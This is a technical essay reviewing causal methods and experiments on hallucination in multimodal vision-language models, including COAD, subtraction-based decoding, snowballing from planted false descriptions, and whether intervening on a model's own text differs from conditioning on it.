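In their illustration the bus is yellow, but the model scores red slightly higher, with a yellow-minus-red margin of $\Delta M = -0.10$. Without the picture, the margin is $\Delta M_{\text{cf}} = -0.25$. Subtracting the second margin from the first gives +0.15, which corrects the answer to yellow. If the model had scored yellow higher without the picture, subtraction would have lowered yellow's margin.

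They first used the correct answers to pick out the attribute pairs where the model's preference without the picture was wrong. On these pairs, subtraction raised accuracy by 13.4 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 7.7 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 17.8 for InternVL3.5-8B. The formula guarantees that subtraction can't lower accuracy on such pairs, so only the size of the gain is informative. On all attribute pairs together, accuracy changed by −0.42, −4.92 and −0.33 points, respectively. Only the change for LLaVA-1.5-13B clearly differs from zero.

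Their percentages and sample sizes let us work out what happened to the other pairs, where the same arithmetic means that subtraction can't help.

| Model | Pairs where the surviving preference is wrong | Answers corrected | All other pairs | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 521 | 70 | 1,857 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 508 | 39 | 1,870 | 156 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73 | 13 | 527 | 15 |

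The preference that remains without the image was wrong in only 12% to 22% of pairs. Unless ties were very common, it was usually right, so subtracting it in every case was likely to do more harm than good.

For claims about direct contact between objects, subtraction lowered the score by 5.3 points with the smaller LLaVA model and 16.0 with the larger. There were only 94 such pairs, so the 5.3-point drop could be due to chance. For object presence, the question closest to object hallucination, subtraction added almost nothing. Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested whether $G$ distinguished correct from incorrect "yes" answers that the model had given with equal confidence. On the hardest part of POPE, $G$ ranked them correctly 51% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

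They say explicitly that $M_{\text{cf}}$ is not a pure language prior. It also reflects the wording of the question, true general knowledge, and whatever visual information survives the replacement. For example, it is general knowledge that buses are often yellow, and this helps with most buses. Somebody else had written the claims used here, whereas a model writes its own caption while seeing the picture, so the prediction that survives the replacement should contain even more true information about the picture.

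### Subtracting only where it helps

One reply is to keep subtraction but use it selectively. The router that Zhou, Hu and colleagues built starts from the original score and changes it only if tests on other pictures have shown a benefit for that type of question. For attributes it uses

$$(1 - \beta)\,M(c) + \beta\,G(c) = M(c) - \beta\,M_{\text{cf}}(c)$$

so $\beta$ sets how much of the surviving preference to remove, from none to all. The router leaves the original score alone if the preference without the picture barely distinguishes the claims, if subtracting it rarely changes their order, or if its direction changes with small changes in the prompt. They fitted the rule on four fifths of the pictures and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation.

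This turned the losses on attributes into gains of 1.56, 1.81 and 1.67 points, all clearly above zero. The gains are modest, and the router needs labelled pictures for calibration and the extra runs, so the approach loses some of its advantage in simplicity. For relations, the router normally doesn't subtract at all.

For object presence, they switched to another correction, which contrasts the model's final scores with those from an intermediate layer. It raised accuracy on the hardest part of POPE by 3.3 to 7.1 points. With the same settings, it changed MME results by −9.9 to +2.5 points, so they recommend it only for the kind of question they had calibrated it on.

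## The experimental view: edit the text, rerun the model and compare answers

COAD and the subtraction methods both try to correct the influence of earlier text. Anyone who can run the model can also measure that influence. They keep the picture, change some of the words, run the model again and compare the answers. Like changing the picture, this needs no identification formula. For a picture $S$, a text $x$ and an edited text $x'$, the effect of the edit on the next word is

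$$P_\theta(y \mid S, x') - P_\theta(y \mid S, x)$$

where $P_\theta$ stands for the model's own predictions.

This experiment measures how much earlier words influence the model, whereas the COAD formula from Tan and colleagues concerns how much they should. A network computes the same scores for a given text no matter who wrote it. If it has learned in training that "knife" goes with "fork", a "knife" typed in by an experimenter raises the score of "fork" just as much as one the model wrote itself.

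### A false description before the question

Planting a whole false description has very large effects. MMHalSnowball, the test from *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, contains 4,973 simulated conversations with planted descriptions. Each began with a photograph and a question with a known answer. ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer, then a detailed description of the picture to fit it. The model under test received the photograph, a request to describe it, the false description as if it were the model's own reply, and then the question. It also answered the same question with no conversation before it.

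The flip rate in the table covers only the questions that a model answered correctly when they were asked on their own. It is the share of these questions for which the model gave the planted answer in the conversation.

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy after the false description | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2% | 15.0% | 78.2% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.1% | 21.4% | 66.1% |
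| CogVLM | 75.2% | 2.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | 52.0% | 23.3% |

Length doesn't explain this. With a correct description in place of the false one, LLaVA's accuracy rose to 89.3%, and with an unrelated question and answer it fell only to 65.4%. So LLaVA relied heavily on the text whether it was true or false. A larger LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters, had the same flip rate. GPT-4V did much better, and in some replies it corrected the false description. (It also refused about 12% of the questions when they came alone, which lowers its starting accuracy and makes its drop look smaller.)

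ChatGPT's descriptions may contain mistakes that the tested model would never make. A preliminary study partly addressed this problem by having GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 describe pictures themselves and then answer questions about their own hallucinations. In conversation, the models repeated the hallucination on more than 59% of the questions they could answer correctly in isolation, so the effect is not just a product of artificial text. But all these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4V did much better than the rest, so flip rates near 80% are a poor guide to current models.

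The same work includes a rare direct comparison between correcting for the text and correcting for the image. The researchers' own decoder runs the model a second time without the conversation history and mixes the two sets of scores:

$$\alpha\,\ell(y \mid S, q) + (1 - \alpha)\,\ell(y \mid S, h, q)$$

Here $h$ is the history and $q$ is the current question. The program sets $\alpha$ separately for each prediction, giving the run without history more weight when the picture strongly affects the answer. This cut LLaVA's flip rate from 78.2% to 53.5%. Visual contrastive decoding, which blurs the picture in its second run, cut it only to 74.6%. This is to be expected, because both of its runs contain the false description.

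Dropping the conversation history lowers accuracy when the history contains the answer. To measure this, the researchers hid a six-digit code in the first reply and asked for it later. LLaVA's accuracy fell slightly, from 92.8% to 91.5%, but mPLUG-Owl2's fell from 96.8% to 90.9%.

### A mistake in the model's own reasoning

Some newer models reason in writing and can zoom in on parts of a picture before they answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Both write some text, call a tool that returns an enlarged crop of the picture, write some more and then answer. With $T$ for the text, $V$ for the crops and $A$ for the answer, the textual and visual effects are

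$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{do}(T), V] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid T, V]$$

$$\text{VE} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{do}(V), T] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid V, T]$$

They score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, so both effects are changes in accuracy.

To edit the text, they gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the model's reasoning, and told it to introduce exactly one mistake that favours a wrong option. If a cart is green, for example, the edited reasoning might call it black throughout. To edit the crop, they shifted and rescaled its frame at random until it barely overlapped the original. V\* contains 191 questions about small objects in detailed photographs, and HR-Bench uses even larger pictures, in 4K and 8K versions.

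| Test | Model | Accuracy, nothing edited | Textual effect (points) | Visual effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | DeepEyes | 89.00% | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| V\* | Pixel-Reasoner | 87.43% | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | 76.25% | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel-Reasoner | 76.06% | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | 70.75% | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel-Reasoner | 73.72% | −3.16 | −0.55 |

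All six textual effects are statistically significant, but none of the visual effects are. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object in them, also made little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models make little use of the visual evidence in their reasoning, but they describe the analysis as a diagnostic probe "rather than strict causal identification".

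That caution seems right, mainly because the two edits differ so much in strength. GPT-4o had the correct answer and wrote an argument for a wrong one, while a displaced crop shows another part of the scene and usually favours no option. A crop in which the cart really is black would be a closer match to GPT-4o's argument. The whole picture also stays in the model's input, so displacing the crop removes only the enlarged view. Many of the original crops were also of little use. From the crops alone, GPT-4o answered the V\* questions correctly for 59% of those from DeepEyes and 41% of those from Pixel-Reasoner.

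The textual effects are also smaller than the contrast suggests. On V\*, DeepEyes lost a net 25 correct answers out of 191 but still answered 76% of the questions correctly, even though its edited reasoning favoured a wrong option. Unless GPT-4o often failed to make the edit properly, the image must have outweighed the text in most cases.

Liu and colleagues then trained their own model, rewarding it for small crops from which another model could answer the question. On V\*, its visual effect was −3.66 points and its textual effect was −17.80 points, each more than twice the size of Pixel-Reasoner's. So a model that makes more use of its crops doesn't necessarily rely less on its text.

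A more thorough edit has a far larger effect. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested CapImagine, a model they had trained to describe in words what a zoomed-in view would show. They deleted its answer to each question and had another language model rewrite its reasoning to reach a wrong conclusion. CapImagine then completed the text with a new answer. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 22.5% on V\* and from 74.1% to 24.0% on HR-Bench 4K.

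CapImagine is based on the same 7-billion-parameter model as DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, so size is unlikely to explain why it lost 63 points on V\* when they lost 8 and 13. The more likely reasons are that the edit covered the whole argument and that CapImagine had no crops to contradict the edited text. An estimate of the effect of earlier text therefore means little unless we know which edit was made and what other evidence the model had.

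Li and colleagues also tested models that use hidden states between words as a kind of visual scratchpad. When they replaced all these states in one such model, Monet, with a single fixed vector, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point on three benchmarks. Monet's hidden scratchpad therefore had almost no influence on its answers, unlike CapImagine's written scratchpad, which had a large influence.

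### What an edited sentence changes

Suppose the edited reasoning calls the cart black and the model answers "black". One explanation is that the text changed how the model interprets the image. In a model like LLaVA, the text can't alter the image encoding, so any new interpretation would have to arise at the text positions, where the hidden states also carry the text's other effects.

Alternatively, the model may have accepted the text as a source of facts, which is often sensible. If the model can zoom in, the text may include details that are hard to see in the full image. In MMHalSnowball, a correct description raised LLaVA's score by 18 points.

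The edit may also have changed the task. CapImagine received an argument with its conclusion missing, which it could complete without using the picture. In MMHalSnowball, the flip rate was close to 100% for questions about objects that exist only in the false description. The researchers suspect that a general tendency to answer "yes" contributes. Accuracy can't separate these explanations because they all lead to the same wrong answer.

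These tests also differ from the problem that COAD addresses. In all of them, the planted text states or directly implies the wrong answer, whereas a model that reads "knife" would have to infer that there is a fork. A direct test would insert "knife" into the caption of a picture with no cutlery and then ask, as a separate question, whether there is a fork. The question should be separate because a model continuing the caption might write "fork" only to complete a stock phrase.

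### Why an irrelevant crop can also move the answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* that when a model's original reasoning is replayed alongside a false crop, the text can still contain what the real crop showed, because the model wrote some of it after seeing that crop. This problem applies to the visual effects above, since Liu and colleagues kept the text fixed when measuring them.

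Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the crops while the model was working, so that everything it wrote afterwards could respond to the false ones. Each false crop had the requested shape but came from a random place in the picture. On V\*, accuracy hardly changed for DeepEyes (83.3% to 83.8%) or Pixel-Reasoner (84.8% to 82.7%), in line with the earlier result. But it fell from 87.8% to 23.6% for Mini-o3 and from 91.1% to 30.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. So only some zooming models ignore their crops.

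Much of the collapse occurred because the models reached the limit of twelve crop requests without having answered. They often identified a crop as wrong and requested another. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 36.6% for Mini-o3. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% without a zoom tool, so the false crops did more harm than just depriving it of useful evidence.

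To isolate what a single crop contributes, Wang and colleagues interrupt the model, insert the marker that introduces its answer, and read off the probability of each option. The gap

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option})$$

runs from −1 to 1. They measure it before the model requests a crop, after the real crop arrives, and after an irrelevant crop arrives in its place. The visual evidence gain is

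$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{irrelevant}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

The text is identical in both versions, including the request for the crop, so its influence cancels and only the difference between the crops remains. These are the averages on V\* (small discrepancies are due to rounding):

| Model | Change in gap, real crop | Change in gap, irrelevant crop | Visual evidence gain |
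|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

An irrelevant crop produces 87% of the improvement that the real crop does for DeepEyes, but none for Qwen3-VL-8B. The average for Qwen3-VL-8B understates how useful its crops can be, because in 64% of cases the gap was already above 0.95 before the crop request and had little room to grow. In the remaining cases, the visual evidence gain averaged 0.55.

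Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of irrelevant crops to the text of the model's own request to zoom in, which could make the model more confident in whatever answer it already favoured. DeepEyes answers about 83% of V\* questions correctly, so extra confidence in its first guess would, on average, look like progress towards the correct answer. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of knowledge.

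The gap could also widen for less interesting reasons. The request contains coordinates, which record where the model located the object and might help with the answer. The measurement could also be partly responsible. DeepEyes never made a second round of requests on V\*, so it usually answers just after the first crop. Interrupting it before the request forces an answer where it would normally have continued, and its probabilities there may be unusually flat. If so, the gap would widen after any crop, because the model would be answering at its usual point. The visual evidence gain isn't affected, since it compares two measurements at the same point.

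### Errors that may begin in the picture

Planting a false statement shows what happens after a mistake, but not where a model's first mistake comes from or whether later mistakes in an ordinary caption depend on it. In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to count these dependent mistakes. For each of 500 samples, they gave GPT-4o the generated text and a correct description of the picture. GPT-4o went through the text sentence by sentence, noted the first hallucination, and labelled each later one a snowball hallucination if it followed logically from the first, or independent if it didn't. In their example, a model mentions a bridge that isn't there and then describes its handrails. They report a high proportion of snowball hallucinations, particularly in descriptions of videos.

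This is a count of errors that fit together, made without editing any text. GPT-4o can judge that handrails go with a bridge, but it can't determine whether the word "bridge" caused the word "handrails". If the tested model mistook a shape in the image for a bridge with handrails, both words could come from the image. Removing the sentence about the bridge and rerunning the model would help show which explanation is right. Zheng and colleagues found that most invented objects recur when the prompt changes, which is some reason to suspect that the errors come from the image.

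Tan and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the problem can start there. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate which objects LLaVA represents as present. For each token, the probe takes the hidden states from all layers of the language model and outputs a probability for each type of object. Its training data came from LLaVA's own descriptions of COCO photographs. If a description mentioned a bench anywhere, they labeled every token in that example "bench", including the image tokens.

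They then applied the probe to a photograph of a skateboarder in mid-air, with no bench in the picture. LLaVA's description ends by mentioning two benches, one on the left and one on the right. The probe gave "bench" a high probability around those words, as expected, but also at several image tokens. The image tokens come before all the text, so whatever the probe picked up there came from the image.

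It is less clear that this was a belief that the photograph contained a bench. The labels record what LLaVA wrote, not what was in the photographs, so the probe learned to predict what LLaVA would mention. If LLaVA often adds benches to its descriptions of skate parks, the probe could score well by recognising a skate park. The language prior might then supply the bench later, without the image encoder having mistaken anything for one. Labels from COCO's human annotators would be better, but even they wouldn't rule this out, because skate parks do tend to have benches. Tan and colleagues also illustrate the result with only one photograph and give no accuracy for the probe. It would be more convincing to alter the hidden states at the high-scoring image tokens, rerun LLaVA and see whether the benches disappear from the description.

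Suppose, though, that the probe is right and LLaVA had already encoded a bench in the picture before generating any text. Earlier text then can't have caused the error, although Tan and colleagues present the result as support for their causal account, in which earlier text leads the model to infer objects that aren't there. Intervening on the text doesn't change $P(z \mid S)$, so it can't correct a wrong estimate that LLaVA made from the picture. COAD can still remove the bench because it also uses a separate object detector's estimate. The probe is therefore better evidence for adding a detector than for treating the text as an intervention.

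## Does intervening differ from conditioning once the image is given?

The café owner with a thermometer makes the same forecast whether they observe hot-drink sales or set them. A multimodal model always has the image. If the image accounts for the confounding between $x$ and $y$, as the thermometer reading does in the café example, then $P(y \mid S, \text{do}(x))$ and $P(y \mid S, x)$ are equal. In that case, the derivation behind COAD is still valid, but it corrects nothing.

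The two predictions differ only in the weights they put on the values of $z$, and a little algebra turns the gap between them into a covariance, taken over $z$ with the weights $P(z \mid S)$:

$$P(y \mid S, x) - P(y \mid S, \text{do}(x)) = \text{Cov}\left[P(y \mid S, x, z),\ \frac{P(x \mid S, z)}{P(x \mid S)}\right]$$

The gap is zero if the image determines $z$, if the text is equally likely whatever $z$ is, or if the next word doesn't depend on $z$. In the example of the blurred photograph, where the probability of a fork was 20%, conditioning gave the word "fork" 32% and intervening gave it 14%, a gap of 18 points. If a sharper photograph lowers the probability of a fork to 1% and the other numbers stay the same, conditioning gives "fork" 7.6% and intervening gives it 5.5%, so the gap shrinks to about 2 points.

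So whether intervening differs from conditioning depends on what $z$ is and how uncertain it remains once the model has the image. Tan and colleagues use $z$ for several things, and the answer is different for each.

| What $z$ stands for | How $z$ and the text are linked | Does $\text{do}(x)$ change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| The objects really in the scene | The scene influences what people write | Yes, if the image leaves the scene uncertain |
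| The image encoding $H_v$ | The encoding influences the text | No |
| The hidden states $h$ at the text positions | The text influences the hidden states | No |

### If z is the scene

A person who writes a caption often knows more about the scene than a model can get from the picture. LLaVA-1.5, for example, can lose small details when it encodes a photograph. LLaVA's instruction data has a direct causal arrow from the objects to the text, because GPT-4 wrote the text from captions and object positions without seeing the pictures.

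The gap between conditioning and intervening exists only if $S$ means the image as the model represents it. If a caption writer worked from the same photograph as the model, their words can't contain anything about the scene that isn't in the photograph. The word "knife" is then evidence about pixels that the model received but did not use. A better image encoder would narrow the gap without any change to the decoder.

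Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, give some evidence that training captions include details models can't see. They turned long human-written captions of photographs into questions and had the model they were about to train answer each question several times. If it was wrong more than 20% of the time, another model edited that detail out of the caption, so "three limousines" might become "vehicles". They trained one copy of the model on the original captions and another on the edited ones. For LLaVA-7B, human raters judged 33.4% of the statements in captions generated by the copy trained on the originals to be false, compared with 17.1% for the copy trained on the edited captions. For PaliGemma, the figures were 20.4% and 18.3%, which is hardly a difference. The raters saw only 20 images per model.

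The LLaVA captions also shrank from 109 words to 55, and they covered 31.8% of the facts in the human descriptions instead of 48.1%. Brevity doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because deleting sentences from the training captions gave a worse balance of accuracy and detail. But the experiment can't show that a model infers details from its own earlier words, because a model trained on captions that count limousines might just learn to guess a number.

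Earlier words can also be evidence about the writer. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any other sequence that starts with diamonds loses, and a sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time. A model trained on players who pick at random chooses its first card by predicting what a winner would have picked. It picks hearts two times in three, because most random players who start with diamonds later pick a heart and lose. After a first diamond, the model would pick two more and win, but its first choice is based on how the random players continued.

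Something similar could happen with captions. A caption that already contains a mistake probably comes from a careless writer, and careless writers make more mistakes. A model that had learned this would hallucinate more after a first error, even if the photograph were clear. Tan and colleagues' formula wouldn't remove this link between earlier and later words, because it adjusts only for the image and the objects in the scene. This is speculative, but it means that a perfect image may not entirely close the gap between intervening and conditioning.

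### If z is the image encoding

Tan and colleagues formally define $z$ as the model's belief about which objects are present, not as the scene itself, and identify it with the part of $H_v$ that encodes objects. They emphasise that $H_v$ stays fixed as the caption grows, because Rule 3 requires that the text not influence $z$.

It does secure Rule 3, but at the cost of making the intervention pointless. If $z$ is a function of the image, then one value $z(S)$ has probability 1 once the image is known, and no text can change that. The sum in their formula has a single term:

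$$P(y \mid S, \text{do}(x)) = P(y \mid S, x, z(S)) = P(y \mid S, x)$$

The right-hand side is what ordinary LLaVA computes already.

The same conclusion follows from the graph. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* calls a variable functional if its direct causes determine it completely, as a country determines its legal driving age. The paper gives a procedure for removing such variables from a graph without changing which effects are identifiable. Removing $z$ from Tan and colleagues' graph leaves three arrows, $S \rightarrow x$, $S \rightarrow y$ and $x \rightarrow y$. The only remaining confounder is the image $S$, which the model receives as input.

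Tan and colleagues argue for intervening by comparing the interventional prediction with $P(y \mid x)$, which leaves out the image. They are right that $z$ confounds that quantity, but a multimodal model uses $P(y \mid S, x)$. They also describe their aim as replacing the usual prediction with $P(y \mid \text{do}(x), z)$. When $z$ and the image are both known, the last step of their derivation replaces $\text{do}(x)$ with $x$.

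A defender could reasonably reply that even if $H_v$ is fixed, what it implies about forks is still uncertain. But the uncertainty is then about whether there is a fork on the table, so $z$ again means the scene and not the encoding.

### If z is the hidden states

Tan and colleagues' informal explanation differs from both. In their opening figure, the word "knife" leads a typical model to represent a non-existent fork in its hidden states $z$, and COAD removes the link between the text and those states. They later write that hidden states may encode objects "based on previous tokens" rather than on the image. This explanation concerns $h$, the activations at the text positions, and is probably the most natural account of how a word could mislead a network.

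But in this story the arrow runs from the text to the hidden states, and $\text{do}(x)$ cuts only arrows into $x$. The arrow $x \rightarrow h$ survives, so the text and the hidden states remain connected and the condition for Rule 3 fails. In place of $P(h \mid S)$, the correct weight is

$$P(h \mid S, \text{do}(x)) = P(h \mid S, x)$$

because the network computes $h$ from the image and the text, wherever the text came from. Using this weight in the sum gives $P(y \mid S, x)$ once more. It is the same situation as when the host waits for a box to be chosen and then puts the prize in it, where Ortega and colleagues note that intervening and conditioning agree.

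To stop "knife" from making $h$ represent a fork, we would have to cut the arrow $x \rightarrow h$ instead. But we can't cut it entirely, because the network's scores for the next word depend on the text only through $h$. If we replaced $h$ with the hidden states for some other text, we would get that text's next word, and we would lose the original sentence's grammar as well as the fork. A useful intervention would have to find the part of $h$ that represents objects and change only that part.

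The formal graph lacks the arrow shown in the opening figure. In it, $z$ depends only on the image, and the only arrow between $z$ and the text runs from $z$ to $x$. Earlier text therefore can't corrupt $z$ in this graph, with or without an intervention.

Tan and colleagues respond to this problem in an appendix by distinguishing two kinds of hidden state: a static state $z$, which comes from the image, and a dynamic state $h$, which changes with every word. The image, $z$ and the text all influence $h$, and $h$ determines the next token. They argue that $h$ can be absorbed into the step that produces $y$, which gives back the formal graph.

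Leaving $h$ out of the graph is valid because $h$ is an intermediate step on the way to $y$, and omitting such a step doesn't change the probabilities of the other variables. But the path from "knife" through $h$ to "fork" is then part of the arrow $x \rightarrow y$. The intervention doesn't change that arrow, so $P(y \mid S, x, z)$ still includes the path's effect. With this reply, the mathematics is consistent but no longer fits the explanation that motivated it, because the path that the opening figure presents as the cause of hallucination is now part of the effect the formula is meant to preserve.

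### The detector replaces a belief

Tan and colleagues also write that COAD intervenes on both $x$ and $z$. I think this describes the running program better than the derivation does.

 The detector supplies a vector $\hat{z}$, and the finetuned model is supposed to use it in place of whatever belief it would have formed itself. In symbols:

$$P(y \mid S, x, \text{do}(z = \hat{z})) = P(y \mid S, x, \hat{z})$$

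Rule 2 allows this step because the image lies on every back-door path from $z$ to $y$. The text is observed on both sides, not intervened on.

This is like the café owner no longer guessing the temperature from drinks sales and instead consulting a forecast by someone who had never seen the sales figures. The forecast would be the same whether the owner observed the sales or set them. The accuracy of the owner's estimate would depend on how good the forecaster is and whether the owner follows the forecast.

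Both conditions apply to COAD. If the detector misses a real fork, it replaces a correct estimate with a wrong one. The finetuned model can also still use "knife" as evidence, despite the extra input. COAD can fairly be described as an attempt to intervene on $z$, but the extra vector only approximates that intervention.

### Typed words and sampled words

A language model's program can be written out completely as a causal model, which makes it possible to check directly whether intervening on the text matters. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this for text-only models. With an image added as another fixed input, and in the notation used so far, each step is

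$$d_t = f(S, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(d_t, u_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = (x_t, y_t)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $d_t$ is its probability distribution for the next token, and $g$ is the sampler, which picks a token using random noise $u_t$. The noise is independent across steps.

In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model answers a question about its favourite colour with "blue" and adds that this is the colour of the sea. Someone then enters the same question together with the sentence giving blue as the answer, and the model continues by thanking the user for asking. They count this as an intervention, even though the text is unchanged. The continuation differs only because the sampler drew new noise. The next-token distribution is the same, because $f$ received the same input.

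A sampled word does carry some information about its causes. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that observing a token makes the noise values that favour it more probable. But that noise has no influence on later steps, so knowing about it doesn't help to predict the next token. (It would if the program reused the same noise at every step.) Hence, for the network's own probabilities,

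$$P_\theta(y \mid S, \text{do}(x)) = P_\theta(y \mid S, x)$$

For the network, then, intervening doesn't differ from conditioning, because there is no hidden confounder inside it for $\text{do}(x)$ to remove. This doesn't answer the question for the scene, where the relevant probabilities are those of the people who wrote the training text. Training fits $f$ to what these people write next, which includes what "knife" implies about a table they could see. The blurred photograph example shows the consequence.

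| Who wrote "knife" | Chance that the picture contains a fork | Suitable probability for "fork" next | What the trained network returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who could see the table | 60% | 32% | 32% |
| The network, from the blurred photograph | 20% | 14% | 32% |

The network returns 32% in both rows because its input is the same in both. The equation above therefore explains how self-delusion arises, rather than refuting the worry about it. A fixed function can't treat its own words differently unless the input marks them as its own, or further training on its own output changes the function.

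The second row assumes that the network's "knife" gives no information about the scene beyond what is in the photograph. This is true for an ideal reasoner with the whole image, since everything the network writes is a function of the image, the prompt and noise. It may not be true for real networks. A model might pick out a small object early in a caption and fail to recover it from the image tokens later, especially as its dependence on the image fades, as Favero and colleagues observed. Its earlier words would then hold information it can no longer get from the image. A decoder that did not use those words as evidence about the scene would lose some correct information along with the delusions, and whether that loss outweighs the benefit of removing the delusions is an empirical question.

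### Text and objects that never occur together

If $z$ is the scene, intervening differs from conditioning, and the formula works only if the text can occur with this image and every set of objects that the image allows. This condition is called positivity. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, trace such conditions to the individual rules of the do-calculus. For captions, the positivity condition above comes from the Rule 2 step, and the Rule 3 step requires only that the image can occur.

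*Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (Im, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes positivity as a key challenge across studies that use language models for causal inference. Long texts make it worse because almost every long text is unique. A neural network outputs a number for any input, even when the probability is undefined, and that number is an extrapolation where the training data had no similar cases.

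COAD's difficult case is a text that mentions a fork paired with an object vector that gives forks a low score. The decoder has to handle this case correctly because a hallucinated fork produces the same mismatch. The training data contains such mismatches, but mostly because of detector errors. The reference captions are generally accurate, so when a caption mentions a fork and the detector gives it 0.09, the detector probably missed a real fork. A model that learns from these cases should learn to rely on the text over the detector, which is the opposite of how COAD should work.

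Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching would supply the missing combinations if the model received the correct object list along with its own mistaken text.

Im and colleagues suggest a different part of the solution. They train a single model on sequences in which the confounder comes first, then the action, then the outcome. To estimate the effect of an action $a$, they sample values $c_1, \dots, c_N$ of the confounder before the action appears, and average the predictions:

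$$P(y \mid \text{do}(a)) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_\theta(y \mid a, c_i)$$

For captions, the model would list the objects in the picture before writing anything else, do this several times, and average its next-word predictions over the lists. Because each list comes before the caption, the word "knife" in the caption couldn't influence the list. This resembles the version of COAD that samples object lists, but needs no separate detector. The method still relies on positivity, and Im and colleagues assume that the causal graph is known and every variable in it is observed, which are strong assumptions for a photograph.

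### Prompts that are evidence

Tan and colleagues also intervene on the user's prompt, although their step-by-step graph has no arrows into the initial prompt, which means that neither the image nor the objects influence what the user asks. If that were true, intervening on the prompt would do no harm, because there would be no arrow to cut.

On some benchmarks it is nearly true. Half of the questions in POPE are about objects that are absent, so a question about a bench is little evidence that there is one. Ordinary users are different. Someone who asks about the dog in a dark photograph has usually seen it, and the question may be the best evidence that the model has. (Users can also be wrong, or can set traps, but that is a reason to weigh the evidence and not to ignore it.)

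The formula is easy to repair for the first answer in a conversation. Let $q$ be the prompt and $w$ the words that the model has written. Intervening only on $w$ gives

$$P(y \mid S, q, \text{do}(w)) = \sum_z P(y \mid S, q, w, z)\,P(z \mid S, q)$$

by the same two rules. The prompt now counts towards the estimate of the objects, and the model's own words don't. COAD can't compute the new weight as it stands, because RTMDet takes only the image as input.

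Once the user replies, the model's words must also stay in the weight, but only as context for the reply, as when the customer corrected the chatbot about the menu.

### Encoders that read the question

Text can't influence the image encoding in LLaVA, but it can in some other models. *iGVLM* (2026) condenses up to 77 tokens of the user's instruction into one vector and uses it to adjust every layer of the image encoder. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) uses an image-generating model as the encoder and gives it the question as its text prompt. The question had only a small effect on the features at low settings, but when the researchers amplified that effect, the features visibly shifted towards the regions related to the question.

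In models like these, an arrow runs from the prompt to $z$, so Rule 3 fails even if $z$ is the image encoding. Separating the prompt from the model's own words solves most of this problem. The encoding then depends on $S$ and $q$, which are both known, and it still doesn't change as the caption grows. But a question about a non-existent bench could still make the encoding more bench-like. Intervening on the caption wouldn't correct this error, because the error would occur before the caption's first word.

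### Models that choose where to look

Models that zoom in on the image cause a deeper problem for the graph. *S1-VL* (2026) contrasts them with models that take the image as a passive input. According to *ConFoThinking* (2026), most models that zoom in choose where to look by writing out a region's coordinates.

The model's text now influences its visual input. If $V$ is the crop, there is an arrow $x \rightarrow V$, and the crop contains real evidence about the objects. COAD's weight $P(z \mid S)$ does not depend on $V$, so the detector's estimate stays the same however tightly the model crops the image.

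The right approach is to intervene on the request and condition on the result, as with the box that a player opens:

$$P(z \mid S, \text{do}(x), V) \propto P(z \mid S)\,P(V \mid S, x, z)$$

Suppose the model zooms in on one side of the plate in the blurred photograph, and the crop shows something like a handle. If such a crop is 90% likely with a fork on the table and 10% likely without one, the probability of a fork rises from 0.2 to 0.69. The zoom request stays in the formula only because it affects how the crop should be interpreted. An empty crop is evidence against a fork if it comes from beside the plate, but hardly any if it comes from the edge of the tablecloth. Blocking all influence of the text on the model's beliefs would therefore also block what the model learns from the crop.

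(For an ideal viewer, the crop would add nothing, because the program computes it from the original image and the coordinates. It helps real models because their encoders lose detail at the scale of the whole picture.)

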